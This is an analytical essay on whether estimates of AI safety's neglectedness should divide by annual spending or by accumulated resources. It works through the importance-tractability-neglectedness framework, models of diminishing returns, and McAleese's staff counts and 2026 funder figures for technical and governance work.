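# Stock and Flow Measures of Resources in Estimates of How Neglected AI Safety Is

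## What neglectedness is divided by

Neglectedness measures how much one extra unit of resources, such as a dollar or a year of someone's work, adds in proportion to the resources a problem already has. Its inverse is crowdedness. Charitable funders and people choosing careers use neglectedness to compare problems, reasoning that a thousand dollars achieves more where hardly anyone has spent money than where governments spend billions. In AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, people use estimates of neglectedness to argue for more money and staff, and to argue over which kind of safety work should get them.

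Estimates of neglectedness divide by the resources a problem already has, which can mean either this year's spending or all spending to date. The total to date may be many times this year's spending in a field that is decades old, but close to it in a field that began three years ago.

### Three factors that multiply

Neglectedness is usually one part of the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework, a method for estimating how much good an extra unit of resources would do on a given problem. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave it a numerical form in late 2014. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the careers advice organisation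 80,000 Hours, is based on that form. The formal definitions below follow *ITN framework*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The figures in the right-hand column are for an invented problem on which the world spends $50 million a year.

| Factor | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved | 1,000 lives for each 1% solved |
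| Tractability | percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources | 0.02% solved for each 1% increase |
| Neglectedness | percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar or person | 2% increase for each extra $1 million |

Multiplying the three factors cancels "percentage solved" and "percentage increase in resources" and leaves good done per extra dollar. In the example, 1,000 × 0.02 × 2 = 40 lives for an extra $1 million.

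MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, write the last two factors more compactly. Let W be the work done on a problem and X the progress made. Then

dX/dW = (dX/%dW) × (1/W)

where %dW is a change in W as a proportion of W. Tractability is the first term on the right, and neglectedness is just 1/W.

W cancels out of the right-hand side, so in principle the choice of W doesn't matter. Suppose the world has spent $400 million on the invented problem over its whole history. Against that total, an extra $1 million is an increase of 0.25%, and neglectedness falls to an eighth of its former value. But the extra million still solves as much of the problem as before, so tractability has to rise eightfold. A 1% increase now costs $4 million instead of $500,000, and it solves 0.16% of the problem. The answer is again 40 lives. 80,000 Hours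 makes a parallel point about whether to count only people who set out to solve a problem or also those whose work helps by accident. Either count should give roughly the same answer if the estimator uses it for both tractability and neglectedness.

That protection is weaker than it looks, because hardly anyone measures tractability afresh for each definition of W. 80,000 Hours considers tractability typically the hardest factor to score, and usually relies on judgement calls for problems that need new techniques. Many comparisons omit it. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' career guide, says that a problem ten times more neglected offers ten times the impact, other things being equal, and those other things include tractability. But two problems that would benefit equally from a doubling of *annual* spending need not benefit equally from a doubling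 of *all spending to date*. Once an estimator assumes equal tractability, nothing offsets the effect of the choice of W on the conclusion.

### Flow, cumulative stock and effective stock

A flow is the amount of resources used per unit of time, such as dollars per year. A stock is the amount that exists at a given moment, and it can be measured in two ways here. The cumulative stock is the sum of all past resources. The effective stock is that sum minus whatever has become obsolete, been forgotten or otherwise been wasted.

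For example, someone who has studied Spanish for 100 hours a year over five years has a flow of 100 hours a year and a cumulative stock of 500 hours. If forgetting has wiped out the benefit of 150 of those hours, the effective stock is 350. A second student who started a year ago and also studies 100 hours a year has the same flow but a cumulative stock of only 100 hours. Ten more hours would add 10% to either student's study this year, but only 2% to the first student's cumulative stock.

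For AI safety, the unit is often the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full-time work or the equivalent from several part-timers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety work had about 300 FTEs in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. The flow in 2025 was therefore about 600 person-years per year. If the field grew linearly, it supplied 300, 400, 500 and 600 person-years in the four years, a cumulative stock of 1,800 excluding work before 2022. If a quarter of that work were now useless, the effective stock would be 1,350.

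Headcounts can cause confusion because they are strictly a stock of people at a given moment, but they measure a flow of labour. Six hundred researchers working full time supply 600 person-years of labour each year. The headcount is the same whether they arrived last spring or have been working for a decade, so a person who reads "600 staff" as accumulated effort is mistaking the current rate of effort for the total. Calculating the cumulative stock requires adding up headcounts over the years, as in the sum above.

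### A flow in the rubric and a stock in the reason

80,000 Hours wrote most of its framework page in 2017. The version online in August 2026 still defines neglectedness by asking how many people or dollars are "currently" going towards a problem, and it still scores flows. A problem with direct annual spending of $100,000 or less scores 12 points, one with $1 million scores 10, and so on down to 0 at $100 billion, a loss of 2 points for each factor of ten. Full-time staff work the same way: one person or fewer scores 12, a hundred score 8, a million score 0. A further column does the same for active supporters. Where the columns disagree, the advice is to take the lowest score, since that is where most of the resources are. (The organisation's own illustration goes astray here. It gives $10 billion a year a score of 4, while its table gives 2.)

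On the same page as the rubric, 80,000 Hours explains that neglectedness matters because returns diminish after a large amount of resources has gone into a problem, since "people take the best opportunities for impact first". This reason concerns past resources, while the rubric scores current ones. If researchers picked the easy results in 2015, those results are gone in 2026, whatever this year's budget is. A field that spent heavily for twenty years and then lost its funding would score as highly neglected on the rubric, even though its best opportunities were taken long ago.

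The same shift between tenses appears in more careful writing. MacAskill and colleagues describe neglectedness in words as how much work "is already being done", then explain why it matters by saying that if a lot of work *has been* done, the easiest parts of the problem will already have answers. They use the symbol W for both current and past work.

The 80,000 Hours career guide does suggest considering how many years people have been working on a problem, and it contrasts the movement to reduce nuclear risk, which dates from the 1950s, with the much more recent effort on AI. A note adds that the relevant quantity is spending within a short window for some problems and spending over the entire history of research for others. The scoring table includes none of this advice, so a reader who fills it in measures a flow without having chosen to.

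### When one year stands in for all of them

The annual figure can be defended on practical grounds, since nobody can track down every dollar ever spent on a problem, but one recent year can be counted. In August 2025 Lizka Vaintrob described when this shortcut goes wrong. She defines neglectedness by the total investment in an area so far, which determines how far its returns have diminished. On her view, a single year's or a single country's spending is only part of that total, and comparing problems by such partial figures is sound only if each figure represents its total about equally well. The comparison fails when funding for one of the problems is growing or falling fast. She thinks the shortcut is safer between problems of a similar type, whose funding tends to rise and fall together.

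The error can be large. Suppose two fields each spend $100 million this year. The first has spent that amount annually for ten years, for a cumulative stock of $1 billion. The second has doubled its spending every year, so it spent $50 million last year, $25 million the year before, and so on, for a total of just under $200 million. Their flows are identical, but the first field is about five times as crowded by cumulative stock. If one field had always spent three times as much as the other, it would be three times as crowded by both measures. The measures disagree when fields have different growth histories, regardless of their size.

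A fivefold error shifts a score on the 80,000 Hours scale by about 1.4 points. The organisation treats a gap of 3 points or fewer between two problems' total scores as a close call and is reasonably confident only when the gap is 4 or more, so an error of this size would seldom change a ranking it was confident in. But the same error could outweigh all other differences between two branches of one field, whose sizes may differ by a fifth.

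### A proxy for something harder to see

Both the flow and the stock are stand-ins. Caspar Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, collected three definitions of the term that were in use, all from 80,000 Hours:

- More resources for the cause would lead people to carry out more promising interventions.
- You care about the cause much more than the rest of society does.
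- Few people or dollars are currently going towards the problem.

Oesterheld argues that only the definition about promising interventions bears directly on how much good extra resources would do. How much society cares and how much it spends are easier to measure, and he expects that most people use them in practice, but they matter only as proxies. If society has already put a lot into a cause, someone has probably taken up the best interventions. He says it is difficult to infer from these proxies how promising the remaining interventions are, because curves of diminishing returns differ in scale and shape.

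MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder define the *leverage* of a problem as how much easier it is to make progress on it now than on average over the whole course of solving it. A problem has high leverage when unusually easy gains remain, even if many people are working on it. 1/W is uninformative when returns are linear, meaning that each year of work achieves as much as the last. Leverage then stays the same however large W grows, so a small W is no reason to prefer a problem.

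Oesterheld's definition, which counts people and dollars, measures a flow because he took it from the same 80,000 Hours page. His argument doesn't depend on using a flow, though. A cumulative or effective stock can also serve as a proxy, and the test for each is how well it predicts whether promising interventions remain.

### Why alignment research and governance may come apart

Technical alignment researchers work on making AI systems behave as intended and on checking that they do. For instance, they try to read a model's internal workings and test whether a model will deceive its users. AI governance work concerns the laws, institutions, standards and company policies that control how people build and use AI. Examples include drafting a bill on safety testing and negotiating an international agreement.

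*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that non-technical safety work, which includes policy, governance and advocacy, grew from about 100 FTEs in 2022 to about 500 in 2025, while technical work doubled. Measured by the 2025 flow, technical work is 1.2 times as crowded as non-technical work, a difference of less than 0.2 points on the 80,000 Hours scale. Adding up the four years on the same straight-line assumption gives 1,800 person-years of technical work and 1,200 of non-technical work, which makes technical work 1.5 times as crowded. Including the years before 2022 would change the ratio again, by an amount that depends on how much of each kind of work was done then.

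The effective stock also depends on how quickly past work loses its value, and there is no reason to expect technical and governance work to lose value at the same rate. The methods and findings of a technical project may stop applying when developers change how they build their models. Governance work produces some durable things, such as a statute, and some fragile ones, such as a working relationship with an official who may lose office at the next election. On the four-year figures above, if more than a third of the technical work had lost its usefulness while all the non-technical work was still useful, non-technical work would be the more crowded of the two.

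## Choosing the measure that fits the reason for diminishing returns

In a crowded field, an extra dollar may achieve little because people have already solved the easy problems, or because too many people are working on the same thing this year. Solved problems accumulate, so a stock is the natural measure of how many easy problems have been solved. People get in each other's way only while they are working, so a flow is the better measure of that interference. The choice of divisor therefore depends on why returns diminish in the field.

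### Easy problems go first

The usual argument for measuring resources as a stock comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt's *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015). He proposed that returns are logarithmic in fields that contain many unlike problems, meaning that each doubling of a field's total resources produces about the same amount of progress. He drew his evidence from drug approvals, experience curves and the history of research.

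In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt explains how the pattern could arise. He treats a field as a collection of problems, each with a benefit and a difficulty, which is the amount of work needed to solve it. He assumes that the difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that hard problems are on average worth about as much as easy ones, and that no single solution is worth far more than the rest.

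Suppose ten problems take about a year of work each, ten take about ten years and ten take about a hundred, and every solution is equally valuable. If researchers always pick the easiest problem left, the first ten solutions take about 10 years of work in total, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. Each roughly tenfold increase in total work adds ten more solutions, so each doubling adds about three.

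Nobody picks problems in exactly that order, so he also looks at two extremes of knowledge, with real researchers somewhere in between. Researchers who knew everything would start with the problems that have the highest ratio of benefit to difficulty. That ratio also ranges over several orders of magnitude, so returns are again roughly logarithmic. Researchers who knew nothing would split their effort equally among all the problems and would still solve the easy ones first.

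The equal split departs furthest from the logarithmic pattern, and Cotton-Barratt tested it in a spreadsheet. He set up 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest took one unit of work and each of the others took 5% more than the one before, so the hardest took about 125. Researchers had solved 16 problems after 200 units of work and 58 after 1,000. An extra unit of work was worth about a quarter as much at 1,000 units as at 200, compared with a fifth under logarithmic returns. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, its value fell by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, covering a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

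The gap appears because problems run out and everyone crowds onto the few that remain. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this happens often, since a growing field usually finds new questions faster than it answers old ones. But he thinks the approximation can break down at the beginning and end of a field.

The argument also applies outside research, but it requires one-off problems that are not too much alike. He gives lobbying for a range of related policy changes as another example. A group that wants twenty different AI rules, from incident reporting that most legislators already like to a treaty that few governments want, faces problems of varying difficulty, much as a laboratory does. The argument doesn't fit a group that has to win the same budget line every year, because that group faces the same problem repeatedly.

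### From doublings to a divisor

Let z be all the resources that people have put into a field so far, and let each doubling of z bring a benefit b. The total benefit V and the marginal value, meaning the good that one more unit of resources does, are then

V = b × log₂(z) + a constant

dV/dz = b ÷ (0.69 × z)

Marginal value is a constant divided by total resources. If each doubling of total resources saves 69 lives, another $1 million saves one life in a field that has spent $100 million and half a life in one that has spent $200 million. The formula doesn't include annual spending, so the return is the same whether a field spent its $200 million over two years or twenty.

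All this assumes that a solved problem stays solved. If developers change how they build AI systems and an old solution stops working, the opportunity that past work used up is open again, and the effective stock is the right divisor.

### Reasons to divide by this year's resources

Some diminishing returns come from crowding, which depends on how many people are working now. Two teams that start the same experiment in the same month duplicate each other's work, which economists who study research call "stepping on toes". A team that started a year later could have built on the result. Some work also has to happen in order. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* compares it to building a skyscraper, where each storey must be finished before the next is started, so labour applied in parallel may have diminishing returns. Ord, who wrote the paper, was less certain of this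 effect than of the others he described, and the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

Other work has to be repeated because its effects don't last. Inspecting an AI company in 2025 reveals little about the model it trains in 2026. If inspectors visit the most worrying sites first each year, the value of one more inspector depends on how many are working that year, regardless of how long the inspectorate has existed. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes such work from the problems he models. His example is distributing insecticide-treated bednets against malaria, where donors scale up an intervention of roughly known cost-effectiveness and nobody expects to solve the problem permanently.

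A flow measure also suits contests with an opponent. In a simple economic model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If safety advocates spend x on a bill and their opponents spend y, an extra dollar raises the advocates' chance by y ÷ (x + y)². When the advocates spend $10 million against $90 million, another $1 million adds about 0.9 percentage points. When both sides spend $10 million, it adds about 2.4. An estimator who counted only the advocates' $10 million would think the two bills equally neglected.

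So the divisor should include both sides' money, but the split between them matters too. If the advocates already hold $90 million of the $100 million, another $1 million raises their share by only about a tenth of a percentage point. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the EA Forum, gives a real example of the difficulty. Campaigns for and against nuclear power both count as resources devoted to climate change, so even if they cancelled each other out, 80,000 Hours' definition would make the problem look less neglected.

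A less obvious reason for a flow applies when other people would reach the result sooner or later anyway. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, first takes a funder working alone, for whom the value of an extra dollar is kB ÷ z. Here B is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, k measures tractability and z is total spending so far. He then supposes that other funders are also paying for the work and will carry on until they succeed. If they spend R a year, an extra dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R of a year. With steadily growing budgets, its value comes to roughly

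p × B ÷ (R × ln(y/z))

where p is the probability of success by the time total spending reaches y. Annual spending has replaced the stock as the main divisor. He tries the formula on nuclear fusion, with $5 billion of annual spending, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year and a 50% chance of success by the time spending reaches a hundred times its present total. The result is $22 of benefit per dollar.

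Some AI safety work fits this description, such as a software tool that several groups are already building. Work that has to succeed before a dangerous system exists fits it poorly, because the gain comes from a better chance of finishing in time, and the divisor is again the stock.

### Both effects in one equation

Research often suffers from exhausted ideas and from crowding together. Economists describe the combination with an idea production function, in which new ideas depend on current research effort and on the ideas that people already have. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

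(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of technology, I is the research effort at that moment, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The larger β is, the harder new ideas become to find as old ones accumulate. The exponent λ accounts for crowding. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5.

Solving the equation turns the flow into a stock. Over any period, the rise in A^β is proportional to the sum of each year's I^λ, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes as cumulative research net of duplication. If 100 researchers work for four years and another 400 work for one, both groups supply 400 person-years, and at λ = 1 they raise A^β by the same amount. At λ = 0.5, the larger group adds 20 to the sum (the square root of 400) and the smaller group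 adds 40 (four times the square root of 100).

Now let Q be that sum over all years to date. If the starting level of technology was negligible, one more researcher this year raises A, in proportion, by

(λ/β) × (I^λ ÷ Q) × (1/I)

The middle term is this year's share of all crowding-adjusted work. At λ = 1, the number of current researchers cancels out and only the cumulative stock remains. When λ is below 1, both matter. With λ = 0.5 and the 2022–2025 staff estimates, technical safety work would be about 1.4 times as crowded as non-technical work, compared with 1.2 times using the flow alone and 1.5 times using the stock alone.

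The evidence that ideas get used up is strong in some industries. Bloom and colleagues report in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. AI has also used up some gains that were available only once. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between a model's size and the amount of data.

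Estimating λ is much harder, because a slowdown caused by too many simultaneous researchers looks much like one caused by scarcer ideas. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate of 3.1 for β across the whole economy between 1930 and 2015, but that estimate assumes λ = 1, meaning no crowding. Erdil and colleagues show that an estimate needs at least four dated measurements of A, and they often find that no measure of research effort explains progress better than assuming effort has no effect. They also cite a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves (2020) that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs.

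AI safety has no measure like chip density to serve as A, so any value of λ for it is a guess. Someone making an estimate can at least calculate the answer at λ = 1 and at λ = 0.5 and check whether the ranking stays the same.

### The matching rule

Tractability must describe a doubling of the same quantity that neglectedness divides by. This rule is easy to break, because people ask "what if the resources doubled?" without saying which resources.

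Suppose a field spends $50 million a year and has a stock of $180 million, and an expert judges that doubling everything invested so far would solve another 10% of the problem. Under logarithmic returns, the next $1 million solves 10% ÷ (0.69 × 180), or 0.08% of the problem. An estimator who keeps the expert's 10% but divides by the annual $50 million gets 0.29%, which is 3.6 times too high. An extra $50 million would double the year's spending but raise the stock by only 28%, solving about 3.5% of the problem.

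This mistake can change the ranking of fields because it inflates scores more for fields with a higher ratio of stock to flow. The ratio is ten after ten years of level spending and about two where spending doubles every year, so the mistake would favour the field with level spending by a factor of five.

A doubling can also last for different lengths of time. Doubling the $50 million annual budget for five years costs an extra $250 million and leaves the field with a total of $680 million instead of $430 million, or 58% more. An expert who pictures a permanently larger field will give a more hopeful answer than one who pictures a single year of doubled funding.

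The measure should also distinguish money from people. Replying to *Against neglectedness*, someone from 80,000 Hours suggested measuring effective resources as the square root of funding times the square root of talent, so that money achieves little without people. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra person then depends only on how many people there already are, and the value of an extra dollar only on the existing budget. Someone choosing a career would therefore divide by person-years, and a donor would divide by dollars. The commenter was thinking of cases where a surge of money makes each new person more valuable, but the formula has that effect only if returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically.

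### Resources still to come

A dollar spent today adds to what other people will spend later. Suppose a field needs its answers by 2030. If someone solves an easy problem now, the colleague who would have solved it next year can work on a slightly harder one instead. By 2030 the field has solved one extra problem. It is one of the harder ones, and how hard it is depends on all the work that people will have done by then.

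*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) assumes that the chance an extra unit of work solves a problem is proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work people will put into the problem before they need the solution. It then compares safety work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at arrival in 20 to 70 years, using estimates from Cotton-Barratt's colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. The median estimates were that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario, and that the late scenario would attract ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario looked about three times as valuable.

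Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work breeds more work, so that 1% more effort to date means 1% more at every later date. The divisor is then the work already done, because the effort needed for a 1% increase is proportional to it. His colleagues' median guess was that the late scenario had received three times as much past work as the early one. Leaving out the relevance factor, this makes early-scenario work 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as valuable as late-scenario work, so late-scenario work is about 1.5 times as valuable. Most of the reversal comes from replacing a stock that includes future work with one that counts only work to date. He considers both assumptions extreme and expects the truth to lie in between.

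Ord's July 2014 essay explains why the value of a year of work depends on when it is done. People are "nearsighted" about distant threats, so early research may address the wrong risk or the wrong version of it. He thought it plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. Work that improved the field's direction or enlarged it could be worth ten times as much early on, and an hour spent recruiting might yield a hundred hours of later labour. He assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, and the penalty for early research is smaller if the wait is shorter. His argument implies weighting each year's work by its relevance before summing it to get the divisor.

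The annual flow also helps forecast expected resources. Two fields may each have a stock of $180 million today, but if one will spend another $150 million before the deadline and the other $700 million, their divisors are $330 million and $880 million.

Some dangers arise before any deadline. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among stronger models, safety research and customers. In the model, part of the risk accrues every month that a capable model exists, and safety research builds knowledge that lowers all later risk. Knowledge gained earlier therefore protects against more risk, so it matters who solves a problem first. If returns are logarithmic, the right divisor is an average of the stock over the dangerous months, somewhere between today's stock and the final one.

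### When a very small stock is a drawback

Dividing by a stock makes an untouched problem look infinitely attractive, but the first dollars often achieve almost nothing. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, yet raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would have made no visible difference to a task that took billions.

Smaller problems also have setup costs. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius (2020) gives the examples of baitfish welfare and the welfare of rodents that people feed to pet snakes. Because nobody works on these issues, newcomers have no earlier findings to build on, can hire only beginners, and must persuade donors to care about something they have never heard of. In a podcast interview quoted under the post, William MacAskill said returns follow an S-curve, rising at first while people work out where they can contribute and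 diminishing afterwards. He counted the infrastructure that AI work had already built as a reason to favour it over equally important newer causes.

Setup work only has to be done once, so a newcomer can use the effective stock to judge whether any remains. The flow can mislead, because a field whose only funder left last year spends nothing now but still has trained people and written-up methods. AI safety as a whole, with about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, has presumably got past the setup stage, but a new specialism within it may not have.

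One commenter replied that tractability should capture this, since an early 1% increase in resources solves very little, and saulius agreed that the formula is true by definition, except when resources start at zero, because any increase is then an infinite percentage. He found it easier to ask directly what an extra person could do. The commenter also proposed stating neglectedness for an investment of a given size, which helps a funder who can invest enough to get past the setup stage at once.

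Some problems produce benefits only once they are completely solved. *Against neglectedness* gives eliminating an infectious disease as an example, and suggests that building safe AI may be another. Someone has to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones, so every hour of work counts equally and returns don't diminish. This objection is weaker when nobody knows how much work the problem needs, because the next hour might be the one that solves it. If the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, Cotton-Barratt's expected returns are still roughly logarithmic.

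Broi's *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* questions the assumption that efforts to change large institutions have diminishing returns. For example, in a chamber of 100 members, a campaign that wins 49 votes changes nothing, and the 51st vote is worth more than all the earlier ones. If campaigners can't predict the count, the expected value of each additional vote changes more gradually, but it may still rise over many votes before it falls.

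### Whether to drop neglectedness altogether

Since total resources cancel out of the framework, some critics would skip them and estimate directly how much good another dollar does. *Against neglectedness* illustrates the problem with the percentage term by comparing a gift of $100 after others have given $100,000, which is an increase of 0.1%, with a gift of $200 after $1 million, which is an increase of only 0.02%. The larger gift scores lower because others had already given more. The essay concludes that even a shallow look at the problem itself provides better evidence. It also objects that people use neglectedness to dismiss causes, as when 80,000 Hours listed about $8 billion a year of US government spending among the arguments against working on climate change.

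A well-funded cause can still have good opportunities if its funders spend badly. The world spends more than $2 trillion a year on scientific research, yet Open Philanthropy found protein-design work there that went on to win a Nobel Prize. However, well-informed donors who share your values will keep moving money until the last dollar does as much good in one cause as in any other. A small budget is then no sign of a good opportunity, and a cause may have no funding because it doesn't deserve any.

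Defenders reply that nobody can investigate thousands of problems in depth, whereas counting staff takes an afternoon. The count also helps them judge whether someone else will do the work anyway. On the protein example, they can say that only one part of a crowded field was neglected, so the mistake was counting too broadly.

Cotton-Barratt offers a mathematical defence. In his model, the amount of further work a problem may need affects tractability only through the logarithm in p ÷ ln(y/z). If a solution might take a thousand times the spending to date instead of ten times, tractability falls only threefold. An error in this amount, which involves the most guesswork, therefore has a limited effect on the estimate, while an error in the stock changes the estimate roughly in proportion.

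Models that calculate the value of spending directly, such as the one in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, also depend on an assumption about the form of diminishing returns. For a single grant with a named team and a plan, a direct estimate is usually better than a count of resources, though the count helps to check whether others would fund it. The count is hard to replace when comparing whole branches of a field, provided that the measure of resources used as the divisor suits the work.

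### Which measure for which work

| Kind of work | Why an extra dollar achieves less | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| One-off problems, in research or policy | Others have already solved the easy ones | Effective stock |
| One-off problems with a deadline | Others will also solve the easy ones before the deadline | Effective stock expected at the deadline |
| Research by many teams at once | Teams duplicate each other, and easy ideas have gone | Stock, after shrinking each year's labour for crowding |
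| Speeding up a result that others will reach anyway | A larger field gains less time from each dollar | Flow |
| Monitoring and enforcement | Staff deal with the most serious cases first each year | Flow |
| Campaigns against paying opponents | Each dollar is a smaller share of the total | Flow, counting both sides |
| A new problem with setup costs | It may achieve more, until someone has paid those costs | Neither; estimate a whole investment directly |

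## Counting what is spent and who is working this year

Estimating the annual flow of resources into AI safety means deciding what counts as safety work, listing the organisations that do it, finding each one's staff or budget, and classifying the result as technical or governance work. Decisions about what to include and how to classify it matter more than small counting errors, and can reverse the ranking of the two branches.

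### McAleese's count of staff

Most people start from the count in Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025. He found organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and compiles reports, and also used data from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. He guessed each organisation's number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work. Where only some staff worked on AI safety, he guessed the share.

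He posted the analysis on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a site that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety. The two versions now differ slightly.

| | EA Forum version | LessWrong version |
|---|---|---|
| Active technical organisations | 68 | 67 |
| Active technical FTEs | 620 | 604 |
| Technical FTEs, including closed organisations | 645 | 629 |
| Non-technical organisations | 45 | 49 |
| Non-technical FTEs | 489 | 500 |

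The technical figures differ because a LessWrong reader noticed that Apart Research, which runs short research events, appeared twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. McAleese promised to delete the duplicate, and the LessWrong table now has one entry of 30. Its rows add up to 629, but the printed total is still 645. The non-technical figures are harder to reconcile because the LessWrong text gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, while the table below it still has the other version's 45 organisations and 489 FTEs. The gaps in FTEs are under 3%, and both versions round to 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs.

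McAleese also fitted growth curves for 2010 to 2025. An exponential curve fitted the technical data best, with organisations growing by 24% a year and staff by 21%. A straight line fitted the non-technical data well, though growth sped up around 2023. The LessWrong version gives non-technical growth of about 30% a year, which must be an average, because percentage growth falls over time when growth is linear. His 2022 model had predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% too few.

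McAleese's curves assume that every organisation had its 2025 staff in every year since its founding, as he acknowledged in the comments, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought at most 30 people worked on catastrophic risks from AI that year, while the model gives about 50. McAleese agreed his figure was too high. Overcounting staff in the early years makes growth look slower than it was.

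The assumption also casts doubt on the apparent fivefold growth of non-technical work since 2022. McAleese's figure of 100 FTEs for that year comes from his earlier post, which used a shorter list. In the 2025 table, the non-technical organisations founded by 2022 have 294 FTEs. If they were already that size in 2022, non-technical work has grown by a factor of only 1.7. The same calculation gives 386 technical FTEs in 2022, compared with 300 in the earlier post. On these two sets of figures, technical work was between 1.3 and 3 times as large as non-technical work that year, which makes any total over past years uncertain.

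### Who is missing and who shouldn't be there

A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley objected that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out the many academics who do safety research without using the label or belonging to such an organisation. The commenter expected this undercount to outweigh the opposite error of including staff who do other work, and put the Berkeley centre's technical staff at about 18 FTEs, against 10 in McAleese's table. Chinese groups were also largely missing from the technical table, which lists only one, a team at Peking University with 10 FTEs.

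McAleese agreed that he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the field. He said his count would miss, for example, a language-model researcher who divides their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. He considered adding an "other" category for such people.

Counting staff at AI companies raised a similar problem. One LessWrong reader was surprised to see only 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, and another thought DeepMind's team had more than 40. McAleese tried to count teams working full time on safety or interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), guided by the companies' research agendas. He conceded that this could miss many people who sometimes work on safety. His non-technical table lists 10 full-time equivalents each for OpenAI and DeepMind and none for Anthropic or xAI. One commenter saw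 a case for including all such companies or none, and McAleese said he would add more.

That commenter worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which McAleese had listed with 25 FTEs. They guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work was on the governance of highly advanced AI, and suspected that he had overcounted staff at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese offered to lower the Cambridge figure.

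Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had all risen since 2022. The reader reasoned that if McAleese keeps discovering people who have been in the field for years, the current count may be 50% to 100% too low. McAleese replied that he had listed more organisations and had also changed his assumption about how they grow. The new assumption would raise the estimates for early years even if the list had stayed the same, so the rise is weaker evidence of an undercount than the missing academics are.

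An undercount changes the ranking only if it affects one branch more than the other. Governance also has uncounted academics. McAleese found 45 researchers with the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar in 2022 and over 300 in 2025.

### Assigning people to a branch

Some organisations have both technical and non-technical staff. McAleese split the UK AI Security Institute into 50 technical and 25 non-technical FTEs, and Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, into 5 and 20. FAR.AI appears only in the technical table, with 15. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces plans to expand from 15 to more than 30 researchers and to start a technical governance division, which will turn research findings into policy proposals. Whether that division's staff count as technical depends on how the term is defined.

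Safety testing is the hardest work to classify as technical or governance. McAleese counted the 100 FTEs at METR, Apollo Research and the technical side of the UK institute as technical staff. They test what AI models can do and how they behave. Their methods are technical, but much of their work is meant to inform governments and company policies. An estimator who classifies staff by the purpose of their work could reasonably count them as governance staff.

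| Change to the LessWrong figures | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs | Technical ÷ non-technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 604 | 500 | 1.2 |
| Count the 100 testing staff as governance | 504 | 600 | 0.8 |
| Leave out the European AI Office, a regulator | 604 | 450 | 1.3 |
| Leave out three training and office-space providers and one grant-maker | 556 | 485 | 1.1 |
| Raise technical staff by 50% for missing academics | 906 | 500 | 1.8 |

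Only reclassifying the testers reverses the ranking. It would also change the tractability estimate, since an expert asked about doubling "governance work" would have to imagine twice as many of both testers and lobbyists.

### Philanthropic money in 2026

Spending figures are easier to update than staff counts because large funders announce their totals. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November by Manifund, a platform for funding public projects, collects figures for individual funders, many of which are estimates.

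| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |

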